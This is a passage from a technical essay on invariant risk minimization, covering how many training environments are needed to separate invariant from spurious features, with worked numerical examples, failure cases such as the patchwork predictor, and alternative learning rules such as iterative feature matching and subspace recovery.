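Rosenfeld and colleagues' main result is that this invariant predictor is the global optimum of the IRM objective if and only if m > d_s. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) later gave the name "environment complexity" to the number of training environments a learning rule needs to find the invariant predictor, given unlimited data from each.

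If the number of environments m is at most the number of spurious features d_s, and the spurious means are linearly independent, the invariant predictor cannot be IRM's optimum. A feature with mean M when Y = 1, mean −M when Y = −1, and variance V gets a coefficient of 2M/V in the optimal classifier. Suppose we combine the spurious features into one, using a unit vector of weights p. In environment e the combined feature has mean p·μ_e when Y = 1 and variance σ_e², so it satisfies IRM's constraint if p·μ_e/σ_e² is the same in every environment. This gives m linear equations in the d_s components of p, which have a solution under the conditions above. Adding the combined feature to the invariant features gives a representation that still satisfies the constraint and contains extra information about Y, so its training error is lower than the invariant predictor's.

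The representation that Rosenfeld and colleagues construct keeps d_s + 1 − m spurious dimensions, where d_s is the total number of spurious dimensions and m is the number of training environments. If there are six spurious dimensions, it keeps all six with one environment, three with four, and one with six. When it keeps several, the classifier uses only one, because the others average zero in every training environment and receive a coefficient of zero. Fewer environments still make matters worse, because the spurious combination that the classifier uses has fewer equations to satisfy and can be a stronger predictor.

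Chen and colleagues show that this failure also occurs when the spurious features are correlated or have different variances. They allow covariances of almost any form and prove that, for m ≤ d_s, some purely spurious combination still has the same optimal coefficient in every environment.

**Enough environments.** We can write any predictor that IRM accepts as a single score, with weights a on the invariant features and b on the spurious ones, whose optimal coefficient is 1 in every environment. By the formula 2M/V, this requires

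2(a·μ_c + b·μ_e) = σ_c²|a|² + σ_e²|b|²

The terms with a are the same in every environment, so 2b·μ_e − σ_e²|b|² must be too. b = 0 satisfies this. A nonzero b has d_s components to adjust, and each environment after the first adds an equation. Once there are more equations than components, only b = 0 satisfies them all, except by coincidence.

### The borderline case

With exactly d_s + 1 environments, there are as many equations as components, so a nonzero b can satisfy them. The proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues rules this out by assuming that a certain ratio of variances to means differs between environments. But with d_s + 1 environments that ratio is always the same, so the proof covers only cases with at least d_s + 2 environments.

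The stated threshold can fail when there are exactly d_s + 1 environments. Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature. The spurious feature has mean 2 and variance 3 in the first environment, and mean 1 and variance 1 in the second. A score that puts weight 2.414 on the invariant feature and 1 on the spurious one has an optimal coefficient of exactly 1 in both environments. It misclassifies 6.9% of cases in the first and 9.6% in the second, while the invariant predictor misclassifies 15.9% in both. IRM therefore chooses a predictor that uses the spurious feature, even though m = 2 and d_s = 1. For other values of the means and variances, this extra solution does not exist or predicts worse than the invariant predictor, and the threshold holds as stated. The failure changes the requirement by only one environment, so the number needed still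 grows linearly with d_s.

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. At test time they reversed that relation. With six or fewer environments, IRM mostly did as badly as ERM, and with seven or more it did about as well as the invariant predictor. In a few runs, IRM found the invariant solution with six environments. They suspect this happened because the better-scoring spurious solution is a single point in that case, and the optimizer can miss it. They had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully, since training otherwise often collapsed to the ERM solution.

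### Two spurious dimensions, worked in numbers

Suppose there are d_s = 2 spurious features and one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. The spurious features have mean (1, 0) and variance 1 in environment 1, and mean (0, 1) and variance 2 in environment 2.

The combination u has weights (1, 2)/√5. In environment 1 its mean is 1/√5 and its variance is 1, so its optimal coefficient is 2/√5, or about 0.894. In environment 2 the mean and variance are both twice as large, so the coefficient is again 2/√5. IRM therefore accepts a predictor that uses u alongside the invariant feature. The table compares this predictor's error with that of the invariant feature alone, in the two training environments and in two others.

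| Environment | Spurious mean | Spurious variance | Optimal coefficient on u | Error, invariant feature only | Error, with u added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.894 | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| 2 (training) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.894 | 15.9% | 11.8% |
| Possible third | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.683 | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| Test | (−1, −1) | 1 | −2.683 | 15.9% | 35.8% |

Adding u reduces the error in both training environments, so IRM scores this predictor above the invariant one. In the test environment, where both spurious features have changed sign, u predicts the wrong label 91% of the time, and the combined predictor's error more than doubles.

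Adding the third environment to the training set rules out u, because u's optimal coefficient in that environment is 2.683. No other spurious combination replaces it, because with three environments the equation above has only one solution other than b = 0, and that solution requires an invariant feature whose mean is at least 2.83 times its standard deviation. Here the mean equals the standard deviation, so the optimum is the invariant predictor.

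Adding a third environment does not always help. One that repeated the first would change nothing, since u already passes there. If the third had mean (1, 1) but variance 3, the optimal coefficient on u would again be 0.894, and IRM would still accept it. An exact match like this would be a coincidence, but a close match is almost as bad in practice. With variance 2.9, the coefficient would be 0.925, and a learner would need a lot of data to distinguish it from 0.894.

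The example can also be seen geometrically. Chen and colleagues represent each environment as an ellipsoid made up of every set of spurious weights whose optimal coefficient in that environment equals a fixed constant. In two dimensions with equal variances, the ellipsoids are circles, and all of them pass through the origin, where both weights are zero. The circles for environments 1 and 2 also cross at one other point, in the direction (1, 2), but the circle for environment 3 misses that point. Chen and colleagues' proof generalizes this example by showing that such surfaces generally meet in an even number of points, so d_s of them that meet at the origin must also meet somewhere else.

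### When a purely spurious predictor wins

In the worked example, the predictor uses spurious information in addition to the invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can also satisfy IRM's constraint using only a combination of spurious features, when m ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent. This predictor makes fewer errors than the invariant predictor in every environment where the combination separates the two labels more clearly than the invariant features do. If the labels are equally common, that happens when the combination's mean, divided by its standard deviation, exceeds the same ratio for the invariant features.

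In the example, this ratio for u is 0.45 in environment 1 and 0.63 in environment 2, compared with 1 for the invariant feature. Used alone, u would be wrong 33% and 26% of the time, while the invariant predictor would be wrong 15.9% of the time. If the spurious means were five times as large, at (5, 0) and (0, 5), the ratios for u would be 2.2 and 3.2. The purely spurious predictor would be wrong 1.3% of the time in environment 1 and less than 0.1% in environment 2, while the invariant predictor's error rate would not change. The equations differ only in scale, so IRM accepts u in both cases.

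Adding environments weakens the spurious combination even before there are enough to rule it out. Suppose that the spurious means are at right angles to one another, all of length L, and that the standard deviation is σ in every environment. A single combination that works equally well in all m environments then has a mean-to-standard-deviation ratio of L/(σ√m). If L/σ = 5 and the invariant features have a ratio of 1, the purely spurious predictor makes fewer errors than the invariant one until m reaches 25, provided there are at least that many spurious dimensions. In the numerical examples that Rosenfeld and colleagues tried, the spurious predictor kept its advantage until the number of environments was on the order of d_s − d_c, which is close to the threshold when spurious dimensions far outnumber invariant ones.

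Low training error is therefore a poor guide, because a learner that meets IRM's constraint and has lower error than the invariant predictor may be using no invariant information.

### What the gradient penalty fails to detect

These results concern the IRM objective itself, with a linear representation. IRMv1 has another weakness that more environments may not fix. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with only two yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and −1. X1 agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while X2 agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

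If the classifier can be any function of the representation, these two environments are enough. The only invariant predictors are 0.8·X1 and the constant zero, and IRM picks the first. But IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would reduce the error. Even in the limit of infinite λ, where no violation is allowed, it accepts two more predictors, both of which depend on X2. One of them predicts 0.956 when both features are 1 and 0.294 when X1 is 1 and X2 is −1. IRMv1 selects this predictor because it has the lowest training error of those that pass. In a test environment where X2 agrees with the label only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM, which has no penalty, and 0.18 for 0.8·X1.

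Adding environments of the same kind does not help, even infinitely many. For a given predictor, the quantity that IRMv1 penalizes is a linear function of how often X2 agrees with the label, so if it is zero at 80% and 75%, it is zero at every percentage. The extra environments can only change which of the accepted predictors has the lowest average error. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 would switch to the invariant predictor if X2 agreed with the label between 29% and 71% of the time on average over the training environments, so the remedy in this case is a different mix of environments.

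The penalty can also be too weak when the training environments are very similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that if spurious features predict well in all such environments, the penalty may stay small during training and become large only in the test environments.

### Counting directions instead of environments

In a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that m > d_s seems unachievable in practice. An image model may have thousands of spurious dimensions, and few datasets come from thousands of environments. But fewer environments are needed if the spurious features change together. Suppose a hundred features describe the background of a photograph, and their relation to the label depends on a single factor, such as how rural the country is. Then the spurious means all lie along one line. With two or more environments,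 these means are not linearly independent, so the lower bound no longer applies. In the linear Gaussian model, if the means vary in only q directions, q + 2 environments are enough, barring coincidences, however many spurious features there are. This may be why three environments were enough in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments, where a single number controlled all the differences between environments.

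Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a similar conclusion for regression. In their model, the spurious features equal Y times a vector μ_e, plus noise, and only μ_e changes between environments. They prove that the invariant features are identifiable, apart from exact coincidences, if the differences between the environments' vectors span all d_s spurious dimensions. Since m environments give at most m − 1 independent differences, this condition requires at least d_s + 1 environments. The condition is not necessary, and they note that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has fewer dimensions or a special structure.

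They also measure how well the differences cover the dimensions, using the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the differences. This eigenvalue reflects the variation in the direction that varies least. If the three vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), as in the worked example, it is 1. If the third vector is instead (1, 0.1), nearly a repeat of the first, it is about 0.008. Both sets of environments identify the invariant features given unlimited data, but the data required grows in proportion to the inverse of the eigenvalue, so the second set needs roughly 130 times as much. In simulations with a fixed number of environments, Zhou and colleagues raised the separation between environments from 0.1 to 0.6, and the share of invariant features that the learner selected correctly rose from 20% to 100%.

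The number of environments needed also depends on how many variables each one intervenes on. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, pursue the more ambitious goal of recovering all the hidden variables and the causal graph among them from a linear mixture. If each environment intervenes on a single hidden variable, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of variables. If each intervenes on several at once, it can grow with the logarithm of the number of variables. The main requirement is that for any two hidden variables, some environment intervenes on the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Ten environments can satisfy this for up to 252 variables. The learner also needs an environment without interventions and data at two different noise levels.

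This result is compatible with the threshold for IRM because it rests on much stronger assumptions. Lee and colleagues' interventions hold the chosen variables constant, which removes whole dimensions from the data, and their method looks for the missing dimensions directly. IRM allows the spurious features to shift in any way and examines only how the features predict the label. The result also depends on the mixture being linear. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) cites an earlier requirement of 2n + k + 1 environments just to find which of n hidden variables are linked, where k is the number of links. Ten variables with 15 links would require 36 environments, and the paper's own method needs more to find the directions of the arrows.

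## Can a different learning rule manage with fewer environments?

Other learning rules can manage with fewer environments if we can assume more about what stays the same across environments. In the linear Gaussian model where IRM needs more than d_s environments, one alternative needs a number that grows roughly with the logarithm of d_s, and another needs only two. Both compare the features within each class, which IRM does not do.

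In the earlier example with two spurious features and two environments, IRM accepted a spurious combination, u, because the label depended on u in the same way in both environments. But among examples labeled 1, the mean and variance of u were twice as large in the second environment as in the first. A learner that requires invariant features to have the same distribution within each class can therefore reject u using only these two environments.

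Some changes to the learning rule don't help. Rosenfeld and colleagues find that several variants of IRM, including one that penalizes differences in error between environments, fail in ways similar to IRM itself.

### Matching features in rounds

Chen and colleagues propose a rule called iterative feature matching. It looks for combinations of the inputs whose variances and covariances, given the label, are the same across environments:

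1. Divide the training environments into groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of independent combinations whose covariance matrix, given the label, is the same in every environment of the group. Discard the other dimensions.
3. Repeat with the next group, starting from the dimensions that remain.
4. Stop when the number of dimensions equals the number of invariant features, which the learner has to know in advance. Then train an ordinary classifier on them.

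The invariant features pass every round, and a rough count of equations suggests how quickly the spurious ones disappear. A projection that keeps k of d_s spurious dimensions has k(d_s − k) adjustable numbers, and each environment after the first adds k(k + 1)/2 equations, one for each variance and covariance. With d_s = 100 and k = 50, that is 2,500 adjustable numbers and 1,275 equations per additional environment. Three environments give 2,550 equations, so a projection that keeps 50 spurious dimensions could pass only by coincidence. A single spurious direction is much harder to rule out, because it has 99 adjustable numbers and each additional environment adds only one equation. Matching all the environments at once could therefore take about as many environments as IRM needs.

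Working in rounds avoids this. The first group of three environments removes just over half of the spurious dimensions, and a second group removes over half of the rest. The second group has to be new because the remaining dimensions already match in the first group, so reusing it would not remove them. At three environments per round, 18 are enough for 100 spurious dimensions and 27 for 1,000, whereas IRM would need 101 and 1,001.

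Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method finds the invariant predictor in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of d_s. The theorem leaves out some logarithmic factors. In the proof, the number of environments per round can also grow with the logarithm of d_s, so the total number of environments needed for the guarantee is closer to the square of the logarithm.

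The proof assumes that, given the label, the invariant features have the same mean and covariance in every environment. The spurious features can have almost any covariance matrix, but each environment must add its own random variation to that matrix in every direction. This rules out repeated environments and exact coincidences.

IRM and ordinary training (ERM) still fail under these assumptions. For ERM, Chen and colleagues prove that any linear classifier with high enough accuracy in every training environment is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means change sign. If the invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the spurious variances are at least 1, the required accuracy is 97.7%. The invariant predictor reaches only 84.1%, so maximizing training accuracy favors the classifier that fails after the sign change.

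In a simulation with 32 spurious dimensions and 3 to 15 environments, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared. Using separate groups of environments seems to matter more for the proof than in practice. On handwritten digits with added noise, a neural network that matched features at three layers reached 77.9% accuracy when every layer used all 12 environments and 75.5% when each layer used its own group. ERM and IRM both reached about 56%.

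### Subtracting averages

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, find the spurious directions by subtraction. The simpler version of their method averages the inputs labeled 1 in each environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount to every such average, so any difference between two averages comes from spurious features. The method keeps only the combinations of input variables whose average over these examples is the same in every environment, then trains an ordinary classifier on them.

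Covering all d_s spurious directions with such differences takes d_s + 1 environments, which is no fewer than IRM needs. But the method needs no condition on the variances and avoids IRM's difficult optimization problem. It also works in the earlier borderline example, where IRM failed with one spurious feature and two environments. There the class averages differ only in the spurious feature, so subtraction removes it.

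More classes can reduce the number of environments needed. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that with k classes, about d_s/k + 1 environments are enough, because each class supplies its own differences between environments. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. This requires the class averages to shift in different directions. In the two-class model here, the averages are mirror images, so the second class doesn't reduce the number. Their version for regression needs d_s + 1 environments.

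### Subtracting covariances

The other version of subspace recovery needs only two environments, however many spurious features there are. Write the input as x = Az_c + Bz_s, where z_c are the invariant features, z_s are the spurious ones, and the matrices A and B mix them. Within a class, the covariance matrix of x in environment e is

Σ_e = σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ

The first term is the same in every environment, so it disappears when we subtract one environment's matrix from another's:

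Σ_2 − Σ_1 = (σ_2² − σ_1²)BBᵀ

The variance of any weighted combination of the inputs, v·x, changes between the two environments by (σ_2² − σ_1²)|Bᵀv|². If the spurious variances differ, the change is zero exactly when Bᵀv = 0, which means v·x contains no spurious feature. The learner finds these combinations by computing the eigenvectors of the difference matrix with eigenvalue zero.

We can apply this to the two environments where IRM failed. The invariant feature c has mean 1 and variance 1 given label 1, and the spurious features s1 and s2 have variance 1 in environment 1 and variance 2 in environment 2. Suppose the learner's only inputs are the mixtures x1 = c + s1, x2 = s1 + s2 and x3 = s2.

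| Within a class | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of x1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of x2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Variance of x3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Covariance of x1 and x2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Covariance of x2 and x3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Covariance of x1 and x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From environment 1 to environment 2, the variance of w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 rises by (w1 + w2)² + (w2 + w3)². This increase is zero only if w2 = −w1 and w3 = w1, so the only combinations with the same variance in both environments are multiples of x1 − x2 + x3, which equals c. A classifier trained on c is the invariant predictor, so, unlike the predictor learned with IRM, it does no worse when the spurious features change sign.

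Any rule in this model needs at least two environments, and they have to differ in the right way. If the spurious variances had been 1 in both environments, every entry in the last column would be zero and the method would learn nothing, however much the means differed.

Variances that are close but unequal are hard to tell apart with finite data. With 1,000 observations per environment, the difference between two estimated variances of about 1 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the method could not reliably detect a change from 1 to 1.05. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a more robust version that combines results from many pairs of environments.

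Chen and colleagues describe a very similar two-environment method but call it "extremely brittle" because it depends heavily on the model. Experiments by Wang and colleagues partly support this concern. With five invariant and five spurious dimensions, the covariance version matched the ideal predictor when given two or more environments, but Wang and colleagues had to alter one of the benchmarks to make the spurious variances differ.

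They also tested both versions on photographs of land birds and waterbirds, treating land and water backgrounds as two environments. On features from a network trained with ERM, the covariance version raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 82.5%, and the version based on averages raised it to 76.1%. On features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, the covariance version raised it only from 53.0% to 55.8%, while the version based on averages raised it to 71.8%. With two environments, the averages can reveal only one spurious direction per class, so this larger gain suggests that much of the background information in the CLIP features lay along very few directions.

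### When the causes themselves shift

The table compares what each rule requires in the linear Gaussian model.

| Rule | What must stay the same | What must change | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | The label's dependence on the invariant features | Spurious means and variances | d_s + 1, or d_s + 2 in borderline cases |
| Subspace recovery, averages | The invariant features' means, given the label | Spurious means, in every direction | d_s + 1 |
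| Iterative feature matching | The invariant features' means and covariances, given the label | Spurious covariances, in every direction | Roughly logarithmic in d_s |
| Subspace recovery, covariances | The invariant features' covariances, given the label | Spurious variances | 2 |

It is plausible that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment when the label causes those features, but much less plausible when the features cause the label. For example, if risk factors cause a disease in the same way in two countries but are more common in one, their distribution among patients will usually differ.

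The worked example shows how much this can hurt accuracy. Suppose that in environment 2, c has mean 2 and variance 2 given label 1, instead of 1 and 1. The best coefficient on c is twice the mean divided by the variance, which is 2 in both environments. The label therefore depends on c exactly as before, and c still satisfies IRM's constraint. But the variance of every combination of x1, x2 and x3 now changes between environments. If we set the covariance version to keep one dimension, it keeps the one that changes least, which is proportional to c − 0.80s1 + 0.45s2. A classifier trained on this combination misclassifies 44% of cases in environment 1, compared with 15.9% for c alone. Adding more environments in which c shifts would not help, because c would still fail the test. The version based on averages would also discard c, since its mean moves from 1 to 2.

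The covariance version can also make the opposite error, treating a spurious feature as invariant when its variance is the same in both environments and only its mean changes.

IRM's weaker assumption can also fail. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) considers environments that affect the label directly, so even the relation between the causes and the label varies. It aims for good average performance in new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones, rather than looking for a fixed relation.

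### Compressing the representation

In some problems, IRM fails no matter how many environments there are. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The invariant feature always equals the label. The spurious feature usually equals it, at a rate that varies between environments. A classifier could give weight 1 to the invariant feature and 0.9 to the spurious one, and predict 1 if the total exceeds 0.95. It would make no mistakes in any training environment, so it would satisfy IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate, even with infinitely many environments. But if the spurious feature took the value 2 in a new environment, the classifier would predict 1 regardless of the label.

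Their remedy is an information bottleneck. Among the predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint and have low enough error, the learner selects the one with the least entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. If the spurious feature agrees with the invariant one 90% of the time, a representation with both features has 1.47 bits of entropy, while the invariant feature alone has 1 bit, so the learner drops the spurious feature. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the predictor's output, which is easier to compute than entropy.

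Adding the bottleneck provably works for linear classification under several conditions. The invariant features must contain all the information in the input about the label, and a gap must separate the two classes. In training, the spurious features must be a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise. The theorem sets no minimum number of environments, and the bottleneck works even when added to ERM, which doesn't compare environments.

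In the linear Gaussian model, however, the spurious features contain information about the label that the invariant ones lack, so a bottleneck alone can favor the wrong features. Suppose the label depends on two independent coin flips, with some noise, and a spurious feature copies the label more accurately than the flips predict it. The spurious feature has 1 bit of entropy and the two flips have 2, so compression favors the spurious feature, and the learner still needs the invariance constraint to reject it. For regression problems where spurious features carry such extra information, Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee requires more than 2d environments for d input dimensions, so adding the bottleneck doesn't reduce the number needed.

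Their simulations show the same difference. In a task where the invariant features were fully informative, IRM misclassified 45% of cases with three environments, and adding the bottleneck reduced this to zero. With six environments, IRM with the bottleneck unexpectedly misclassified 43%, while ERM with the bottleneck misclassified only 2%. In a task where the invariant features were only partly informative, three environments left every method misclassifying nearly half the cases. With six, IRM's error fell to 14% without the bottleneck and 19% with it.

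The classification guarantee also requires the causes to stay within the range of values seen in training, though their distribution may change. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this limit, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success when a gap separates the classes. Several boundaries fit through the gap, and they classify cases outside the training data differently. Linear regression avoids this problem because a line estimated over one range also determines the predictions outside it.

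### Limiting the number of features

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) addresses a failure that arises only with finite data. If there are more features than observations, a linear model that uses all the features can fit every training label exactly. Its error and its IRMv1 penalty are then both zero, regardless of which environments the data came from. The method therefore limits the number of features the predictor can use.

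In their linear model, the spurious features are effects of the target, with noise levels that differ between two environments. By their theorem, if the limit equals the number of invariant features, the correct set has the lowest loss once each environment has enough observations. The number of observations required grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found that the proof mixed up quantities computed from a sample with those of the full distribution. In their corrected analysis, the number required still grows logarithmically with the total number of features, but it also grows polynomially with the number of invariant ones.

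Two environments are enough here partly because the learner receives the features separately, as it does when choosing among observed variables. Mixing the features can remove this advantage. In the worked example, the invariant combination x1 − x2 + x3 uses all three inputs, so a learner limited to one or two inputs could not find it.

The limit does seem to help with a neural network, which can learn to separate the features first. Zhou, Lin and colleagues trained networks on two environments of handwritten digits whose color was a misleading clue to the label. When they widened the hidden layers from 160 to 640 units, IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 68.5% to 60.2% without the limit and rose from 70.0% to 73.6% with it.

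A preference for simpler explanations can also make additional environments look more informative than they are. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* reports that its method sometimes improves when identical environments are added. It attributes part of this improvement to the method's prior, which penalizes spurious variables more heavily with each added environment, even a copy.

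## Does any number of environments suffice when the relations are nonlinear?

When the relations are nonlinear, no finite number of environments is enough without further assumptions. A learner that can use any function of its inputs can ignore the spurious features near every training environment and rely on them everywhere else. Adding environments only enlarges the region where it ignores them. A finite number can be enough if we restrict the functions the learner can use, if the inputs take finitely many values, or if the candidate causes are observed.

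### Why counting equations stops working

A linear predictor has d coefficients, and each environment generally removes one degree of freedom in choosing them, so a finite number of environments can rule out every wrong linear predictor.

If a nonlinear predictor can be any function, the learner can choose its output separately at every point of the input space, so a finite number of equations leaves infinitely many functions. If the predictor is a neural network and we count its weights instead, we would need millions of environments, and even then the equations might not be independent. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would still remove one degree of freedom, but they could not state a nonlinear version of "linear general position" and prove that almost all sets of environments satisfy it. They also suggested that in some problems, even two environments may be enough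 to rule out every noncausal representation, because the average of Y given such a representation would differ between them.

### A predictor that changes its behavior away from the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the idea of removing degrees of freedom is simply wrong in the nonlinear case. Their theorem keeps the Gaussian model in which IRM needs more than d_s environments, but the learner now sees an arbitrary invertible function of the features instead of a linear mixture. Suppose the spurious features have variance 1. In each environment, the examples labeled 1 form a cluster in the d_s-dimensional space of spurious features, centered on the mean μ_e, and the examples labeled −1 form another, centered on −μ_e. The theorem constructs a predictor as follows:

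1. Draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_s) around the center of every cluster, for some ε greater than 1.
2. If an input's spurious features fall inside any ball, predict from the invariant features alone.
3. If they fall outside every ball, use all the features, with the weights that ordinary training (ERM) would give them.

We can call this the patchwork predictor. With d_s = 100, a training example typically lies about 10 units from the center of its cluster, and ε = 2 gives the balls a radius of 14.1. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

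exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8) = exp(−12.5) ≈ 0.0000037

or about 4 in a million. This is only an upper bound, and a direct calculation puts the share closer to 1 in 100 million. On all the other training data, the patchwork predictor is identical to the invariant predictor.

The IRMv1 penalty does not prevent this. Only examples outside the balls contribute to the penalty, which shrinks with the square of their share. On those few examples, the patchwork predictor uses more information than the invariant predictor, so its error is often lower. With enough spurious dimensions, its objective value can be lower too. The number of observations needed to tell the two predictors apart would grow exponentially with d_s.

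Suppose there are two training environments, whose spurious means are each 20 units long and at right angles, and that the spurious mean in a new environment is minus their sum. The new clusters are centered 20 units from the nearest ball's center, and their examples typically lie about 22 units from it, well outside the radius of 14.1. The patchwork predictor therefore uses the ERM weights on almost every example, and because the spurious relation has reversed, it is almost always wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the error rate in such cases is at least about 97.5%. Their result requires that the new mean be far from all the training clusters, that the reversed correlation be strong enough to outweigh the invariant features, and that the ERM weights work reasonably well in every training environment.

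Reversing the mean of a single training environment would not cause this failure, because the new examples would fall in the balls around the clusters with the opposite label, where the predictor still uses only the invariant features.

Changing the penalty does not solve the problem either, because the theorem also covers variants of IRM, such as one that penalizes differences in error between environments. If the noise had a bounded range and the balls contained all of it, the patchwork and invariant predictors would give the same output on every training example, so no rule based only on outputs on training data could distinguish them.

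Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation "memorize" them. This is true of the most damaging cases, but the bound on the training data holds wherever the training environments lie, and only the new environment has to be far from them.

### Covering the space of environments

Each additional environment adds two balls, and the patchwork predictor can still fail anywhere outside them. To rule it out, the balls would have to cover every place where the spurious features might fall. Suppose that region is a ball with only twice the radius of the small ones. In 100 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2^100, so covering the region would take at least 2^100 small balls, or about 6 × 10^29 environments.

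Coverage takes far fewer environments if they vary in few directions. If the spurious means all lie along a line 200 units long, 20 environments spaced 10 units apart would put almost all new examples inside a ball. The number needed therefore depends on how many directions the environments vary in and how far they vary, as well as on the number of spurious features.

However, Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that a learner with such thorough coverage would hardly need an invariance method. Either ERM or training that minimizes the error in the worst environment should then do about as well.

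### A failure with only four possible inputs

In the earlier example with two yes-or-no features, IRMv1 fails even with infinitely many environments, but for a different reason. The features X1 and X2 are each 1 or −1, so there are only four possible inputs and no distant region where a predictor could change its behavior. Kamath and colleagues explain the failure with a short derivation that they credit to Léon Bottou.

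Write the predictor as w1X1 + w2X2. Let a be the average of X1·Y, which is 0.8 in every environment, and b_e the average of X2·Y, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero if

w1² + w2² + 2a·b_e·w1w2 = a·w1 + b_e·w2

in each environment. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2a·w1w2 = w2. One possibility is w2 = 0, which gives the invariant predictor 0.8·X1 and the constant zero. The other is w1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625, which gives w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)) = ±0.331. None of these solutions depends on b_e, so all four pass in every environment of this kind.

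The two unwanted solutions exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, that is, if X1 agrees with the label more than about 85% or less than about 15% of the time. In Arjovsky and colleagues' colored-digit task, the corresponding figure was 75%, so these solutions did not exist.

The table compares the solution with w2 = 0.331 to the true average of Y in the two training environments.

| Input | Prediction | Average of Y, X2 agrees 80% of the time | Average of Y, X2 agrees 75% of the time |
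|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The prediction is too high in the first row and too low in the second. IRMv1 checks only a weighted sum of these errors, which is zero in both environments. The full version of IRM compares the average of Y for each value of the representation, so it rejects this predictor. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two environments of this kind determine which predictors are invariant in all such environments.

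### When two environments settle the matter

Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance in a few environments guarantees invariance in a whole family of them. They show that it is not enough for the family to change continuously, using a counterexample in which a number θ between 0 and 1 indexes the environments. As θ rises to 1/4, X1 keeps agreeing with the label 90% of the time and only the rate for X2 changes. Beyond 1/4, the rate for X2 stays at 70% and the rate for X1 falls toward zero. A learner trained on all of the infinitely many environments with θ below 1/4 still wrongly identifies X1 as a stable predictor.

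An analytic family cannot change course like this because, roughly speaking, its behavior over any small range determines its behavior everywhere. For analytic families in which the inputs and the target take finitely many values, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough for the full version of IRM. A representation groups the possible inputs into sets, and it is invariant if the average of Y within each set stays constant across environments. If the average for some set changes across the family, the probability that it is the same in two randomly chosen environments is zero. There are finitely many sets, so the probability that this happens for any of them is also zero.

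This theorem allows very complicated functions but assumes unlimited data. A black-and-white image of 14 by 14 pixels has about 10^59 possible values, so there are about 2^(10^59) sets of images. Many of those sets could have almost the same average in two environments without being invariant, and no real dataset could reveal the difference.

The guarantee is also weaker for IRMv1 and for infinite input spaces. In both cases the proof needs training environments that fill a continuous range, which no finite number can do. Kamath and colleagues do not know whether a finite number could be enough for full IRM when the input space is infinite. The continuous-range result doesn't contradict the patchwork predictor theorem, because the result requires exact invariance. With Gaussian noise, the patchwork predictor violates exact invariance, but only on a few examples in a million.

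### Three causes of failure

These results, together with the linear threshold, involve three different problems. Adding environments reliably solves only one of them.

| Problem | Example | Effect of adding environments |
|---|---|---|
| Too few environments | Linear model with m ≤ d_s | Solves it, if they differ in enough directions |
| A penalty that does not capture invariance | IRMv1 with two yes-or-no features | None, unless the new mix favors a different accepted predictor |
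| Functions that can behave differently in each region | The patchwork predictor | Helps only near the new environments |

A neural network trained with IRMv1 on a few datasets could have all three problems at once, so a poor test result does not show which one caused it.

A learner that avoids all three can still choose a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features. Each feature alone gives an invariant predictor, but the two together do not. If the second feature predicts slightly better in the training environments, IRM selects it. But in some other environments the second feature is almost always zero, and the selected predictor does no better than a constant.

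### Restricting the functions

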